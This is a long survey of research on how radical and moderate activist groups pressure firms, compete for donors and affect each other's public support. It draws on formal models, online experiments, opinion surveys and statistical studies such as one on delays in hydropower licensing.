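Radical groups reach harder firms because they have more to gain from a victory. Suppose each group demands 60 units instead of 40. A campaign against the hard firm now has an expected gain of 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than the campaign costs, so the firm makes 10 units of reform to prevent it. Every other firm must also reform more to forestall a campaign. The middling firm would have to make 35 units of reform, so it prefers to wait and accept an expected loss of 21.6. Baron finds that radical groups bring about broader forestalling than moderate ones do. This effect has a limit, because a higher demand can also lead a firm that would have reformed quietly to risk a campaign, as the middling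 firm does.

Some firms are too hard for any group to threaten directly, so activists have targeted their suppliers and customers, as RAN did with the loggers. Baron argues that these campaigns mattered most because they exposed many more firms to the threat of a campaign. More firms then began to regulate themselves, some in partnership with activist groups, and these partnerships drew groups from confrontation toward cooperation.

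Most of the reform in this market comes from firms that never face a campaign, so Baron concludes that activists and their donors want the threat to cover as many firms as possible. But nobody sees this reform happen. In the example, funding a fifth group obtains 27.5 units of reform from every soft firm and ends campaigns against them. The fifth group would win no concessions of its own, so a donor who judged groups by their victories would conclude that the money had achieved nothing. Only a group or donor with an aggregate objective has a good reason to fund the fifth group.

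### When fundraising wastes money and when it brings in more

Economists have studied competition for donors mainly among charities and aid organizations. *Goodwill bazaar*, a 2010 paper by Gani Aldashev and Thierry Verdier, is a standard starting point. In its model, organizations with somewhat different projects divide their time between the project and fundraising, and the result depends on whether total donations are fixed.

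If it is fixed, fundraising is an arms race. Suppose that donors will give 100 in all, that each group's share equals its share of the total time the groups spend on fundraising, and that a group achieves its money multiplied by the time it has left. With n groups, each does best to spend a fraction

(n − 1)/(2n − 1)

of its time on fundraising. Two groups spend a third of their time on it. They raise 50 each, which is what they would have raised if both had asked half as often, and they lose a third of what they could have achieved. Four groups spend three-sevenths of their time. *Goodwill bazaar* likewise finds that fundraising rises with the number of organizations when the market is fixed. New organizations may then enter in excessive numbers, because each counts the donors it takes from others as a gain. Whether there are too many depends on how efficient fundraising is, though in an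 earlier version of the work Verdier and Aldashev (2007), in *NGO Competition and the Markets for Development Donations*, found that there usually are.

The result reverses if fundraising attracts new donors and the organizations cooperate in finding them. Each organization then raises less as their number grows, and too few enter. A likely reason is that one group's appeal may lead a person to start giving to another group, so no group gets the full benefit of its effort.

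Appeals from confrontational and cooperative groups can help each other. Aldashev, Marini and Verdier (2014), in *Brothers in alms*, imagine a donor whom Greenpeace contacts. She dislikes its methods and gives nothing, but the appeal makes her care more about the environment, so she is more willing to give when the World Wildlife Fund calls. This is a radical flank effect that works through donors, like the one Haines looked for in the finances of civil rights organizations. But too many appeals can annoy people and reduce what every group receives.

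Aldashev and colleagues expect an appeal to help other groups most when the issue is new to the public, the groups cannot aim their appeals at particular people, and donors see the groups' projects as very different. When donors know the issue well and the groups do similar work and can target likely donors precisely, each appeal mostly takes money from the other groups.

Jaag (2026), in *Competition with a Common Purpose*, a working paper, separates the two effects of an appeal and asks how groups choose between kinds of appeal. He calls the money that an appeal adds to the cause "lift" and the money that it moves between groups "shift". If a small increase in fundraising changes a group's own income by L + S and its rival's by L − S, then L measures the lift and S the shift. The group gives its rival's results a weight ρ between 0 and 1, where 0 is an own objective and 1 an aggregate one.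 If both groups use money equally well, the increase is worth

(1 + ρ)L + (1 − ρ)S

to the group for each unit that a donation achieves, and 2L to the cause. The group overvalues its appeal by (1 − ρ)(S − L).

Suppose a group can afford one of two appeals. A mailing to its rival's supporters would bring it 10 in donations, 8 of which would otherwise have gone to the rival. An advertisement about the issue would bring it 6 and its rival 4. If the group gives its rival's donations a weight of ρ relative to its own, the mailing is worth 10 − 8ρ to it and the advertisement 6 + 4ρ, so it chooses the mailing when ρ is below one-third. The mailing adds only 2 to the two groups' combined donations, while the advertisement adds 10.

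Groups with closer purposes therefore choose appeals that bring in more new money, but they do not necessarily spend less on fundraising. Jaag concludes that foundations and federations that want to reduce waste cannot change the choice between the two kinds of appeal with a flat charge or cap on all fundraising, since the same charge on both cancels out. To change that choice, a funder has to favor one kind, for example by matching the money groups spend on joint campaigns for the cause.

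Jaag also gives two reasons why groups that agree completely can still compete. A group may value its own survival, reputation or independence apart from anything it achieves, in which case it gains by moving money to itself. Moving money to a group that does better work can also be useful. These results depend on the model's assumptions about what groups value, and Jaag has not tested them on data.

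Groups can agree to limit fundraising, but such agreements often break down. In December 1984 World Vision broke an understanding with the Australian Council of Churches by running a national television appeal for the Ethiopian famine that competed with the council's Christmas appeal. World Vision later became Australia's largest voluntary agency. Joint appeals have worked better in emergencies, as with Britain's Disasters Emergency Committee. Aldashev and colleagues explain this with a model in which each organization cares only about its own project, and organizations can form alliances that set fundraising for all their members. An alliance lasts if the competition that would follow a breakup is bad enough to deter members from leaving.

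Fierce competition makes agreements to limit fundraising easier to sustain. When donors know the issue and see the organizations as interchangeable, as they often do after a disaster, one organization's extra fundraising provokes the others to do more, so a member that leaves the alliance gains little. Leaving is more attractive under a rule that the remaining members stay together and keep restraining themselves than under a rule that the whole alliance dissolves. By contrast, when a confrontational group and a cooperative group press firms on a new issue, donors know less about the issue and see the groups as quite different, so an agreement between them would probably be fragile. The groups also have less to gain from limiting their appeals, and if each group's appeals help the other, they need an agreement to fundraise more.

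### What changes when the groups press firms

The fundraising models assume that what one organization achieves does not depend on another's budget. For example, moving a donation between two equally good famine charities changes little for the hungry. In private politics, the threat externality makes a cooperative group more effective when a confrontational group has more money, so the split between them matters even if the total is fixed. If a cooperative group's mailing took donors from the confrontational group, the cooperative group could end up with more money but a worse agreement with the firm. Jaag's model allows one group to use money better than the other, but it takes each group's effectiveness as given and does not let it depend on the other's budget.

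Fundraising also becomes harder to separate from the work itself. An aid agency takes time from its projects to appear on television, but a campaign against a famous company both puts pressure on the company and advertises the group. This reduces the waste from competitive fundraising, but it gives groups a reason to choose targets for the attention they attract. VoxDev's *How does funding influence sectoral and geographic spread of NGOs?* introduces work by Aldashev, Marini and Verdier on a similar problem in aid, where organizations crowd into child sponsorship and microcredit because these appeal to donors more than rehabilitation projects do.

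The same thing can happen with targets. Suppose victory over a famous firm would bring in 24 in donations and victory over an obscure firm 10, and two groups could win against either firm at the same cost. If both choose the famous firm, they get 12 each. Neither moves to the obscure firm, because a group that did would get only 10. Together they raise 24 instead of 34, and the obscure firm changes nothing. The loss grows if other firms notice the pattern. In the industry of ten middling firms, reform came to 150 units because every firm had reason to worry. If all four groups always pursued the best-known company, the other nine could safely ignore them.

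Groups can also fail to coordinate when donations are not at stake. In Glachant and Moineville's model, they can get stuck praising good firms. Suppose there are two groups, and each can identify half of the firms that reform or half of those that do not. Under the model's formula, about 57 percent of firms regulate themselves if both groups praise and 67 percent if both expose, but only 50 percent if just one group switches to exposure. A foundation that funds both groups could solve this by asking them to switch together.

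The most recent theory adds little to this. Other models from 2024 to 2026 that Jaag cites deal with public grants to charities, charities' reactions to each other's fundraising, and misconduct by charity staff. None appears to cover several activist groups choosing among firms, and Baron's market for activism remains the closest model.

### Funding a leader with different values

Heyes and Oestreich (2017), in *The Optimal NGO Chief*, find that a donor who can choose which group to fund but cannot direct its decisions usually does best to pick one whose leader's values differ from the donor's own. In their model, a regulator finds out which firms behave badly, and the group makes the public angrier about bad behavior. If the public is easily roused, more anger leads the regulator to inspect less. A donor who cares only about the environment then does better with a leader who is more sympathetic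 to business, because the regulator partly makes up for the group's restraint by inspecting more. If the public is harder to rouse, the regulator inspects more when the group campaigns more, and a donor with some sympathy for business does better with a greener leader. Heyes and Oestreich suggest that this could help explain why mild-mannered citizens give to Greenpeace.

The principle can apply without a regulator. In the industry of ten firms, a donor who values reform at 1 per unit would not want a campaign against the hard firm, since it would cost 10 and produce 8 units of reform on average. The firm knows this, so it does nothing. If the groups' leaders valued reform at 1.5 per unit, they would be willing to campaign, and the firm would make about 6.7 units of reform to prevent it. The donor would then get this reform without a campaign, because the leaders were willing to run one that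 the donor would not have wanted.

The same leaders would do worse against the middling firm. It would now need to make 23.3 units of reform to satisfy them, so it would wait instead. The donor would give up a guaranteed 15 units for an average of 6.4 and would also have to pay for some campaigns. Whether a fiercer leader is worth funding therefore depends on whether most firms in the industry are too hard for moderate groups to threaten or are already reforming to keep those groups away.

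### Who pays when another group takes the credit

Credit can decide whether a campaign takes place. In an invented example, a firm will sign an agreement with a cooperative group only if a confrontational group campaigns first. The campaign costs the confrontational group 10 and is sure to succeed. Success brings in 24 in donations, which donors divide between the groups according to the credit they give each. Both groups care only about money.

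Suppose a campaign would cost the confrontational group 10 and lead the firm to sign an agreement worth 24 in total to the two groups. The cooperative group's name would be on the agreement, and donors would give it 70 percent of the credit, so it would receive 16.8 and the confrontational group 7.2. The confrontational group would lose 2.8 by campaigning, so it does not campaign, the firm does not sign, and neither group gets anything, although the campaign would have been worth 14 to them together. Without help, the confrontational group campaigns only if it gets at least 10/24 of the credit, or about 42 percent.

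A transfer from the cooperative group to the confrontational group can restore the campaign. The confrontational group breaks even if it receives 2.8, and any payment between 2.8 and 16.8 leaves both groups better off than no campaign. A payment of 5 leaves the confrontational group with 2.2 and the cooperative group with 11.8. The payment has to be larger if the campaign might fail. At a 60 percent chance of success, the confrontational group needs 5.68 in advance, and the cooperative group can expect to keep 4.4. If the chance of success is below 42 percent, expected donations do not cover the cost, and no payment from the proceeds can make the campaign worthwhile for both groups.

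Such transfers may not happen. A confrontational group that is paid in advance can spend the money on something else, and if payment comes later, the cooperative group has already received its donations and has no need to pay. Groups that expect to work on many firms together have some reason to keep their word, but a contract would be awkward because a group that collected a firm's endorsement fee while paying for the pickets outside its stores could be accused of extortion. If the firm found out, it would probably trust its partner less, and donors who support the cooperative group because it avoids confrontation might leave.

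The groups may also disagree about what the campaign contributed. Staff who spent a year negotiating with a company may believe that it would have signed without the campaign, and so see a request for money as a demand for a share of their own success. The payment also strengthens an organization that will ask the same donors for money next year, so Jaag's point about groups that value their own survival applies even if both groups want the same reform.

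Free-riding makes matters worse when there are several cooperative groups. Suppose two of them would each get 8.4, half of the 16.8, if the campaign takes place. Either could pay the 2.8 and keep 5.6, but each would rather the other paid. If they cannot talk to each other, the balanced outcome is for each to pay with probability two-thirds, since a group then gets 5.6 on average whether or not it pays. The campaign goes unfunded one time in nine. With three cooperative groups, it goes unfunded about 35 percent of the time. With seven, each group's share is 2.4, which is less than the payment, so no group would pay alone, even though the campaign is worth a net 14 to the groups together.

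A donor who supports both kinds of group, as the Tides Foundation could, can avoid most of these problems by paying the confrontational group directly. The donor still has to know which campaigns mattered. A foundation that rewarded groups for signed agreements would reproduce the 70–30 split in its own grants, and the confrontational group would again be short by 2.8. Donors know least about the campaigns that firms forestall, because these produce no agreement, news story or burst of donations. Donors can also free-ride on each other. Someone who wants the reform but dislikes the tactics may give to the cooperative group and hope that others will fund the confrontational one.

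## Experiments and public surveys on moderate and radical groups

The bidding model assumes that firms offer a cooperative group more as another group's threat grows, and that the cooperative group notices this. Baron and colleagues ran their internet privacy game online, partly to see whether ordinary people behave this way. Other researchers have studied whether one group's harsh tactics or radical demands change what the public thinks of a more moderate group.

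### Playing the groups and the firms

Baron and colleagues recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and divided them into five panels. One panel played PrivacyPlus, the cooperative group, two played the firms Adcom and Tracker, and two played Stryker, the confrontational group. One Stryker panel asked PrivacyPlus for money for a campaign that would be equally harsh whichever firm it targeted, while the other could set a different budget for each firm. The researchers dropped anyone who failed either of two questions about the setting, and any firm player who lowered a bid when the threat grew. That left 837 responses, or 72 percent of the total.

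The 161 people who played PrivacyPlus could give Stryker 0, 10 or 20. Afterward they reported whether they had tried to maximize what their own group achieved or what both groups achieved.

| Gift to Stryker | Players with an own objective | Players with an aggregate objective | All players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 11 | 52 |
| 10 | 22 | 59 | 81 |
| 20 | 5 | 23 | 28 |
| Mean gift | 4.7 | 11.2 | 8.6 |

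In the model, a group with an own objective gives 10 and a group with an aggregate objective gives 20. Of the 161 players, 32 percent gave nothing, 50 percent gave 10 and 17 percent gave 20. Only 45 players gave the amount that matched their stated objective, and the average gift for each objective was about half the amount the model predicts. Baron and colleagues infer that the players who gave nothing had missed the connection between Stryker's threat and the firms' bids. Players who thought that PrivacyPlus depended heavily on Stryker's campaign gave more, which supports this reading.

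The stated objectives are weaker evidence because players were asked about them after making their decision. Someone who had just given away 20 had a reason to say that she cared about both groups. The briefing also helped players see the connection by telling them that their appeal to the firms depended on how much harm Stryker could do, and that they were willing to contribute to its campaign. A real cooperative group gets no such briefing, and its staff may prefer to credit their own negotiating. Baron and colleagues, however, argue that professionals should be more aware of the connection than online workers because they have learned from experience.

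The people who played Stryker did not follow the model. When they had to request one budget for both firms, players whose objective covered only their own group should have asked for nothing, and players whose objective covered both groups should have asked for 20. On average, they asked for 11.4 and 9.2, respectively. Baron and colleagues suggest that players who cared about both groups worried about what a gift would cost PrivacyPlus and overlooked what it would gain from higher bids. If real confrontational groups reason the same way, they may be too hesitant to ask their allies for money.

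### Favor for the firm with the better record

Both kinds of activist favored Adcom, the firm that already had a basic privacy policy. The PrivacyPlus players chose between randomly generated bids, drawn from the same range for each firm, and 69 percent chose Adcom. Even when Adcom's bid was lower, 53 percent chose it, although their pay depended on the size of the bid they accepted. Credit for the 10 that Adcom had already given up may explain some of this preference but not all of it, because Adcom was just as popular when its bid was lower by more than 10. Players were more likely to pick Adcom if they expected to get a strong policy from the firm they chose, which suggests that they also saw Adcom as the more reliable partner.

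Stryker players who could set separate budgets spent about 12 against Adcom and 21 against Tracker. This resembles the sorting of firms that Baron's earlier model predicts, but here it resulted from the players' preferences. A company that adopts a modest policy early may therefore face a milder threat and get a cheaper partnership later.

The players in the firms' roles seem to have expected this, since Adcom players bid less than Tracker players on average. Both bid more as the threat grew. In the model without favoritism, bids reach 50, 65 and 72 at the three levels of harm, and the average bids were 8 to 14 lower. Uncertainty about which firm PrivacyPlus favors would lower bids in this way. Caution would too, because a losing firm suffers the same harm however low its bid was, while a winning firm pays for every unit it bids beyond what it needed. But caution does not explain why Adcom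 players bid less than Tracker players.

To combine the decisions, Baron and colleagues drew one participant at random for each role, put their choices together, and repeated this 120,000 times for each version of the game. When PrivacyPlus decided the gift, the harm averaged about 41, while Adcom's bids averaged about 49 and Tracker's about 51. The endorsement alone was worth 20, so the firms offered roughly 30 extra to avoid a harm of 41. On these figures, the cooperative group captured about three-quarters of the threat externality that the model predicts. Adcom won the partnership about two-thirds of the time.

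The rise in bids with the level of harm is weaker evidence than it appears. Each firm player saw the three levels of harm in order from mildest to harshest, which encourages a higher bid each time. The study also dropped players who lowered a bid, which removed the clearest evidence against the prediction. The size of the bids is more informative, because the screening did not require players to offer far more than the endorsement was worth.

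Baron and colleagues also asked the activist players how extreme the two groups' tactics seemed. The answers had no significant effect on gifts to Stryker or on the choice of partner, but Stryker players who saw PrivacyPlus as more moderate spent more against Tracker, perhaps because they expected a mild partner to settle for a weak policy and wanted to make up for it. These questions test only how activists see each other, so they cannot show whether a firm or a customer would like PrivacyPlus better because Stryker looked extreme.

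The experiment, which its designers call a calibration and not a test of the theory, has other limits. The participants never interacted, so no firm could learn from losing a partnership and no group could build a reputation. The stakes were tiny. For PrivacyPlus players, 67 game dollars were worth one real dollar, so a gift of 10 game dollars that raised the winning bid by 15 would have earned them a net of about seven real cents. The rules also guaranteed the shield, which real firms cannot count on.

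### Harsh tactics help a moderate group a little

Simpson and colleagues used the invented groups described earlier to study how the public responds. Their two experiments had 1,116 and 1,656 American participants from an online panel, with Republicans, Democrats and independents recruited in equal numbers. Each person read about one group, whose tactics and demands varied between participants, and then about a second group that was the same for everybody. In the animal rights experiment, the second group held peaceful demonstrations for better treatment of farm animals.

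In the other experiment, which concerned the climate, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The second group lobbied governments, organized petitions and peaceful demonstrations, and trained local communities to manage their infrastructure and natural resources.

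| Attitude toward the second, moderate group | Animal rights (1 to 7), first group peaceful | Animal rights, first group harsh | Climate (100-point scale), first group peaceful | Climate, first group harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for it | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | not measured | not measured | 48.9 | 53.1 |

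Harsh tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group in both experiments, but only by a small amount, about one-seventh of a standard deviation. A person who read about a harsh first group would support the moderate group more strongly than a person who read about a peaceful one roughly 54 times in 100. The second experiment strengthens the finding because Simpson and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting the data and reproduced the result on a different issue with a larger sample.

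Radical demands had much less effect than harsh tactics. In the climate experiment they had no detectable effect on any attitude toward the moderate group, and in the animal rights experiment they raised identification with that group but not support for it. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people outside a movement trust what a group does more than what it says it wants. Radical demands may even cancel the benefit of harsh tactics. In the animal rights experiment, harsh tactics raised support for the moderate group from 4.90 to 5.32 when the other group's demands were moderate, but only from 5.12 to 5.17 when they were radical. The difference between these gains falls just short of statistical significance, and the climate experiment showed no clear sign of a similar pattern, so it may be due to chance.

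In the animal rights experiment, harsh tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. Radical demands reduced its support even more, from 4.46 to 2.53. These changes would hurt a movement that cares about the total support for its groups, but might help one that needs a single respectable group to negotiate for it. Participants' views on wider questions did not change. Those who read about harsh tactics were no less willing to cut back on meat and no less favorable to climate policies.

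Simpson and colleagues explain the moderate group's gain in support by arguing that the harsh group makes it look less radical, which makes it easier for people to identify with it and so leads them to support it. The data fit this explanation, but the researchers measured each step without manipulating it, so some people may identify with a group because they already support it. In the climate experiment, people who had read about harsh tactics also thought that others were more likely to support the moderate group. Once Simpson and colleagues accounted for that belief, the remaining effect of the harsh tactics on support was negative, which suggests that some dislike of the harsh group spread to the moderate group.

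Two features of the design affect how the result applies to firms. The comparison is between a harsh group and a peaceful one, and no participant read about the moderate group alone. The gain therefore shows the effect of an existing group turning harsher. A new group appearing where only a moderate one was active might have a different effect. The moderate groups were also not partners of any company. One demonstrated outside the headquarters of meat producers, and a firm might see it as a threat even if the public thought it peaceful.

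### Radical demands can make people less willing to act

People who read that a group wants to abolish meat may react differently when the group asks them personally to stop eating it. *Moderate Versus Radical NGOs* (Espinosa and Treich, 2021) tested such appeals at the University of Rennes in France in 2019, on 307 people, mostly students, with an average age of 22. Between ten and two days before the session, participants filled in an online questionnaire on their diet and on ten justifications for eating meat, such as that it is natural or necessary for health.

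In a third of the laboratory sessions, participants read no text. In the others, they read a page of arguments about health, the environment and animal suffering. The moderate version ended with a request to eat fewer animal products and avoid those from intensive farming, and the radical version ended with a request to stop eating animal products altogether. The texts were identical apart from the title and the final paragraph. Two French animal welfare organizations, Welfarm and L214, published them online, so that the messages were ones real groups were willing to use.

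Agreement with the justifications for eating meat fell by 5.2 percentage points among readers of the moderate text and by 3.4 points among readers of the radical one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement did not change among participants who read nothing. Espinosa and Treich then let all participants donate part of €10 to an animal protection charity, sign two real petitions, and subscribe to a 21-day newsletter on plant-based eating.

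| Action | Average over all participants | Effect of the moderate text | Effect of the radical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation out of €10 | €3.26 | +€0.58 | +€0.14 |
| Signing a petition against intensive chicken farming | 65% | −1.7 points | −16.5 points |
| Signing a petition for daily vegetarian meals in schools | 71% | −8.1 points | −13.4 points |
| Subscribing to the newsletter | 41% | +3.7 points | −1.8 points |

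The effects in the table compare readers with people who read nothing, after adjusting for differences in diet, politics and background. Only the two effects of the radical text on the petitions are statistically distinguishable from zero. Espinosa and Treich had committed in advance to judging the result by a single score from 0 to 1 that combined all four actions. Without adjustment, the average scores were 0.52 with no text, 0.53 with the moderate text and 0.46 with the radical one. The gap between no text and the radical text is significant only after the adjustment, which puts it at about 0.07 points. If the text had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise about 4 times in 100, or about 5 in 100 after a further adjustment for how much participants had contributed in a game about shared resources. The result therefore suggests, but does not firmly establish, that the radical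 text lowered the score.

The radical text persuaded people but made them less willing to act, which Espinosa and Treich attribute to reactance, the tendency to resist when one feels pushed. They estimate that the change in beliefs raised the combined score by 0.014 and that resistance lowered it by 0.078. For the moderate text, the two effects roughly cancel. However, they did not measure irritation or any other emotion directly, and their estimate for resistance is the effect that remains after accounting for beliefs.

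The most interesting outcome for moderate groups is the petition against intensive chicken farming, because it asks for the kind of reform they seek. People were less likely to sign it after reading a demand to give up meat. Simpson and colleagues found no such harm to wider support. The difference may come from who was being asked to change. Participants in the Simpson study read about a group's campaign against farms and companies, while the readers in Rennes were asked to change their own diet. If so, a radical group is less likely to damage its moderate allies when it directs its demands at a company rather than at the company's customers.

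Espinosa and Treich did not try to measure a radical flank effect, since nobody read both texts, and they say its overall direction is an open question. They also ask why radical groups are so common if radical messages backfire. One possible answer is that such groups speak mainly to people who already tend to agree with them and keep donating. The evidence from Rennes for this is thin. People who had been generous in the shared-resources game took more action after reading either text, but not detectably more than generous people who had read nothing.

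### Reactions to realistic and real protests

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic setting, showing people invented newspaper articles about a protest movement. In the British experiment, with 485 participants, the movement opposed a university's cuts to its sustainable catering. In the American one, with 455, it opposed fracking. The results only partly repeat those of Simpson and colleagues. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, while in the American one it reduced support for the radicals. People who sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly to tactics, so surveys of the general public may understate the reaction among a movement's potential donors and members, who matter most for the competition over money.

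Extreme protest can also hurt a movement as a whole. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who also worked on the Simpson experiments, ran six experiments with Chloe Kovacheff on causes including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that extreme protest reduced people's identification with each cause. The researchers call this the activist's dilemma, because the tactics that draw attention also put people off. The later finding about moderate groups suggests that a movement could ease the dilemma if the public can tell its groups apart.

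In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British group that campaigned against new oil and gas projects, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and co-authors (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in nationally representative polls before and after the protest, and asked about Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organization. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, their account of the results, reports that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with greater support for Friends of the Earth (p = 0.004) and greater identification with it (p = 0.007). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the p-values do not show how large the change was.

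One advantage of the survey is that people heard about the protest through ordinary news reports, which often criticized it. They also had up to two weeks to confuse the groups, which partly answers the worry that laboratory participants compare two groups only because they read about them minutes apart. But the survey did not randomly assign people to hear about Just Stop Oil. A United Nations climate summit took place in the same month, and people who followed the news more closely because of it might have become both more aware of Just Stop Oil and warmer toward Friends of the Earth. The result is good evidence that the protest did not badly damage the moderate organization, but weaker evidence that the protest helped it.

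*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, a 2026 study of German news media, cites studies in which disruptive climate protest reduced support for activists or their policies, studies that found no such harm, and studies that found increased concern about the climate. It says these conflicting results often come from differences in research methods. The results also differ partly because researchers measured different outcomes. The same protest can make its organizers unpopular, leave opinion on policy unchanged and help another organization in the same movement, so a study that measured only one of these outcomes would report a negative, null or positive effect depending on which it chose.

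These experiments covered causes that most participants already knew, such as meat, fracking and climate change. With a newer cause, such as the risks of AI, a harsh protest might be the first thing a person hears about the movement. Whether a moderate group then gained would depend on whether the person later heard of it and saw it as a different kind of organization.

### From public support to what firms concede

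None of these studies involved a real company deciding what to give up. The game with PrivacyPlus comes closest, but online workers played the firms and bid with pretend revenue. The other studies measure the public's opinions or small actions, which can affect a firm only indirectly.

In the bidding model, a moderate group's endorsement may be worth more to a firm if the public thinks better of the group. In the climate experiment, harsh tactics by another group raised support for the moderate group by about 5.5 percent. Suppose, as a crude assumption, that the value of an endorsement rises in proportion, from 20 to 21.1. The winning bid would then rise by 1.1. A gift of 10 to Stryker's campaign raises both the harm it can do and the winning bid by 15. Unless the value of an endorsement is far more sensitive to public support than this, a moderate group gains much more from a radical group's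 ability to harm a firm than from looking reasonable by comparison.

Public opinion also affects the threat itself. In the version of Baron and Diermeier's model where the firm can fight back, a campaign is more likely to succeed when the public sympathizes with it. Suppose a campaign has a 50 percent chance of success and harsh tactics cut sympathy by a quarter, about as much as they cut support for the harsh group in the animal rights experiment. If the harm to the firm and the firm's resistance stay the same, the chance of success drops to 43 percent. But harsher tactics may also do the firm more harm, which would raise that chance. The loss of sympathy also matters less if the harm does not depend on the public, as when a group blocks a warehouse or frightens off a lender.

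A group can also claim victory while public opinion remains hostile to it. Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, saying the government had met its demand to stop licensing new oil and gas extraction in the North Sea. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) recounts that commentators had repeatedly accused the group of harming its own cause. The policy change does not settle that dispute, because the group was only one of many influences on the government. A poll showing that people disliked the protests would not settle it either.

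## Statistical studies of campaigns, partnerships and donations

Players in the privacy game risked a few cents, and survey respondents risked nothing. Researchers have used license files, newspaper reports of protests, the accounts of civil rights organizations and patent records to study decisions with real money at stake. Each of their studies covers only part of the sequence in the bidding model.

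### Hydropower projects under two kinds of pressure

The most detailed study, Grandy and Hiatt's *The Radical Flank Revisited* (2023), examined what happened when opponents of hydroelectric plants in the United States both protested and filed formal objections. A plant needs a license from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and the Clean Water Act of 1972 allows the state where it would operate to delay the license or attach conditions to it. Opponents range from Trout Unlimited and the Audubon Society to small groups devoted to one river. They argue that turbines kill fish and that plants damage riverbanks and water quality. They can hurt a company by persuading the officials whose permission it needs, even if they don't persuade the company or its customers.

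The data cover 778 license applications from 1987 to 2019. By the end of the period, regulators had approved 88 percent, 5 percent had been withdrawn or rejected, and the rest were pending. Because refusals were rare, Grandy and Hiatt studied how long approval took. The average wait was 1,695 days, and some applicants waited more than 20 years.

They measured moderate pressure by the objections that activists filed during the public comment period, and radical pressure by protests that newspapers reported. They counted a protest if it concerned the same waterway and had taken place within the past three years. Protesters generally wanted regulators to refuse the license, while objectors asked for measures such as protecting a river's other uses. Sixteen percent of applications drew a protest at some point, and 12 percent drew both kinds of pressure. Because protest without objections was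 rare, the data provide little evidence about the effect of protest alone.

The statistical model explains the logarithm of the waiting time t:

log t = Xβ + z,

where X contains the two kinds of pressure, their combination and facts about the firm and the state, β contains the coefficients, and z is random variation. A coefficient b multiplies the wait by e^b, so 0.641 means a wait 1.9 times as long. The table shows the coefficients for the combination. The ranges follow from the published standard errors and would contain the true effect about 95 times in 100 if the model were right.

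| Regulators' freedom to interpret the law | Yearly observations | Coefficient | Change in waiting time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 5,885 | 0.286 | 33% longer | 23% shorter to 130% longer |
| High | 4,735 | 0.641 | 90% longer | 25% to 189% longer |
| Low | 1,150 | −0.401 | 33% shorter | 4% to 53% shorter |

Across all states, the combination had no detectable effect. The other two rows split the data by regulatory discretion, officials' freedom to interpret and apply the law. To measure it, Grandy and Hiatt used an index of the number and strictness of state property rights laws, which reduce discretion by making it harder for officials to restrict what owners do with their land. The combination added 1,526 days to the average wait where discretion was high and cut 560 days where it was low.

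Grandy and Hiatt attribute the difference to who takes the blame. An official with wide discretion is responsible for the decision, so a protest threatens her reputation for competence and independence. She cannot give the protesters what they want, but she can satisfy the objectors and hope that this ends the trouble. An official with little discretion can blame the legislature that wrote the rules. Legislators answer to voters on many other issues, and they can dismiss both the objectors and the protesters as extremists. Grandy and Hiatt compare this to the American abortion debate, where politicians used arson attacks on clinics to discredit moderate opponents of abortion.

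The result held in several other tests. Grandy and Hiatt replaced the index with the number of state agencies that had a say in licensing, from one to seven, because an agency that shares a decision can blame the others. The combination slowed licensing where few agencies were involved and sped it up where there were many. They found the same pattern among only the applications that had drawn objections, which is the closest test of whether protest makes moderate pressure more effective.

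In states with low discretion, the negative coefficient on the combination of objections and protests means that the two together delayed licensing less than their separate effects would suggest. Objections lengthened the wait in these states, so an application that drew both kinds of pressure could still take longer than one that drew neither. The estimate rests on few cases, because the two coincided in only 1.8 percent of the yearly observations. If these were spread evenly, about 20 fell in states with low discretion. The index may also measure more than discretion, because a legislature that passes many property rights laws is probably less sympathetic to environmentalists in other ways.

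As a test of the bidding model, Grandy and Hiatt's study is limited mainly by its outcome, which is delay in licensing. Delay harms a company, but most objectors wanted changes to a project, and Grandy and Hiatt did not measure whether licenses ended up with better protection for fish or rivers. The objectors may have won concessions during the extra years, or nervous officials may have taken longer to approve the same plant. The regulator also differs from the firms in the model because it does not compete with anyone for a moderate group's endorsement. In an exploratory result closer to the shield the model predicts, the combined pressure hindered licenses less when hydropower companies dealt early with the concerns of regulators and moderate groups.

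### Donations to civil rights organizations

Haines's financial data are older and much rougher. They show a pattern over time, and the organizations he studied pressed governments, not firms. His evidence therefore bears on how radicals affect moderates' fundraising, but not directly on what firms concede.

He collected data on the outside income of seven organizations from 1952 to 1970. Morgan lists them, from most moderate to most radical, as the National Urban League, the NAACP, the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Outside income was money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies, other organizations and government.

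The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total rose dramatically during the 1960s. After 1965 the income of SNCC and CORE generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' income. In Jaag's terms, the growth in the total means that some of the money was new to the cause rather than shifted from radical groups to moderate ones, although the figures do not show what brought it in.

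Morgan objects mainly to the data. Haines estimated or lacked figures for 46 percent of the outside income, and he explained the gaps in three pages of small-print footnotes. She also questions his choice of organizations. He argued that the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers had made moderates more acceptable, but left both out of the financial analysis. The timing is also a problem, because the moderates' income began to rise in 1957, three years before students founded SNCC, so SNCC cannot have started the increase. SNCC may have added to the increase later, but many other things changed in those years, and there was no similar movement without radicals to serve as a comparison.

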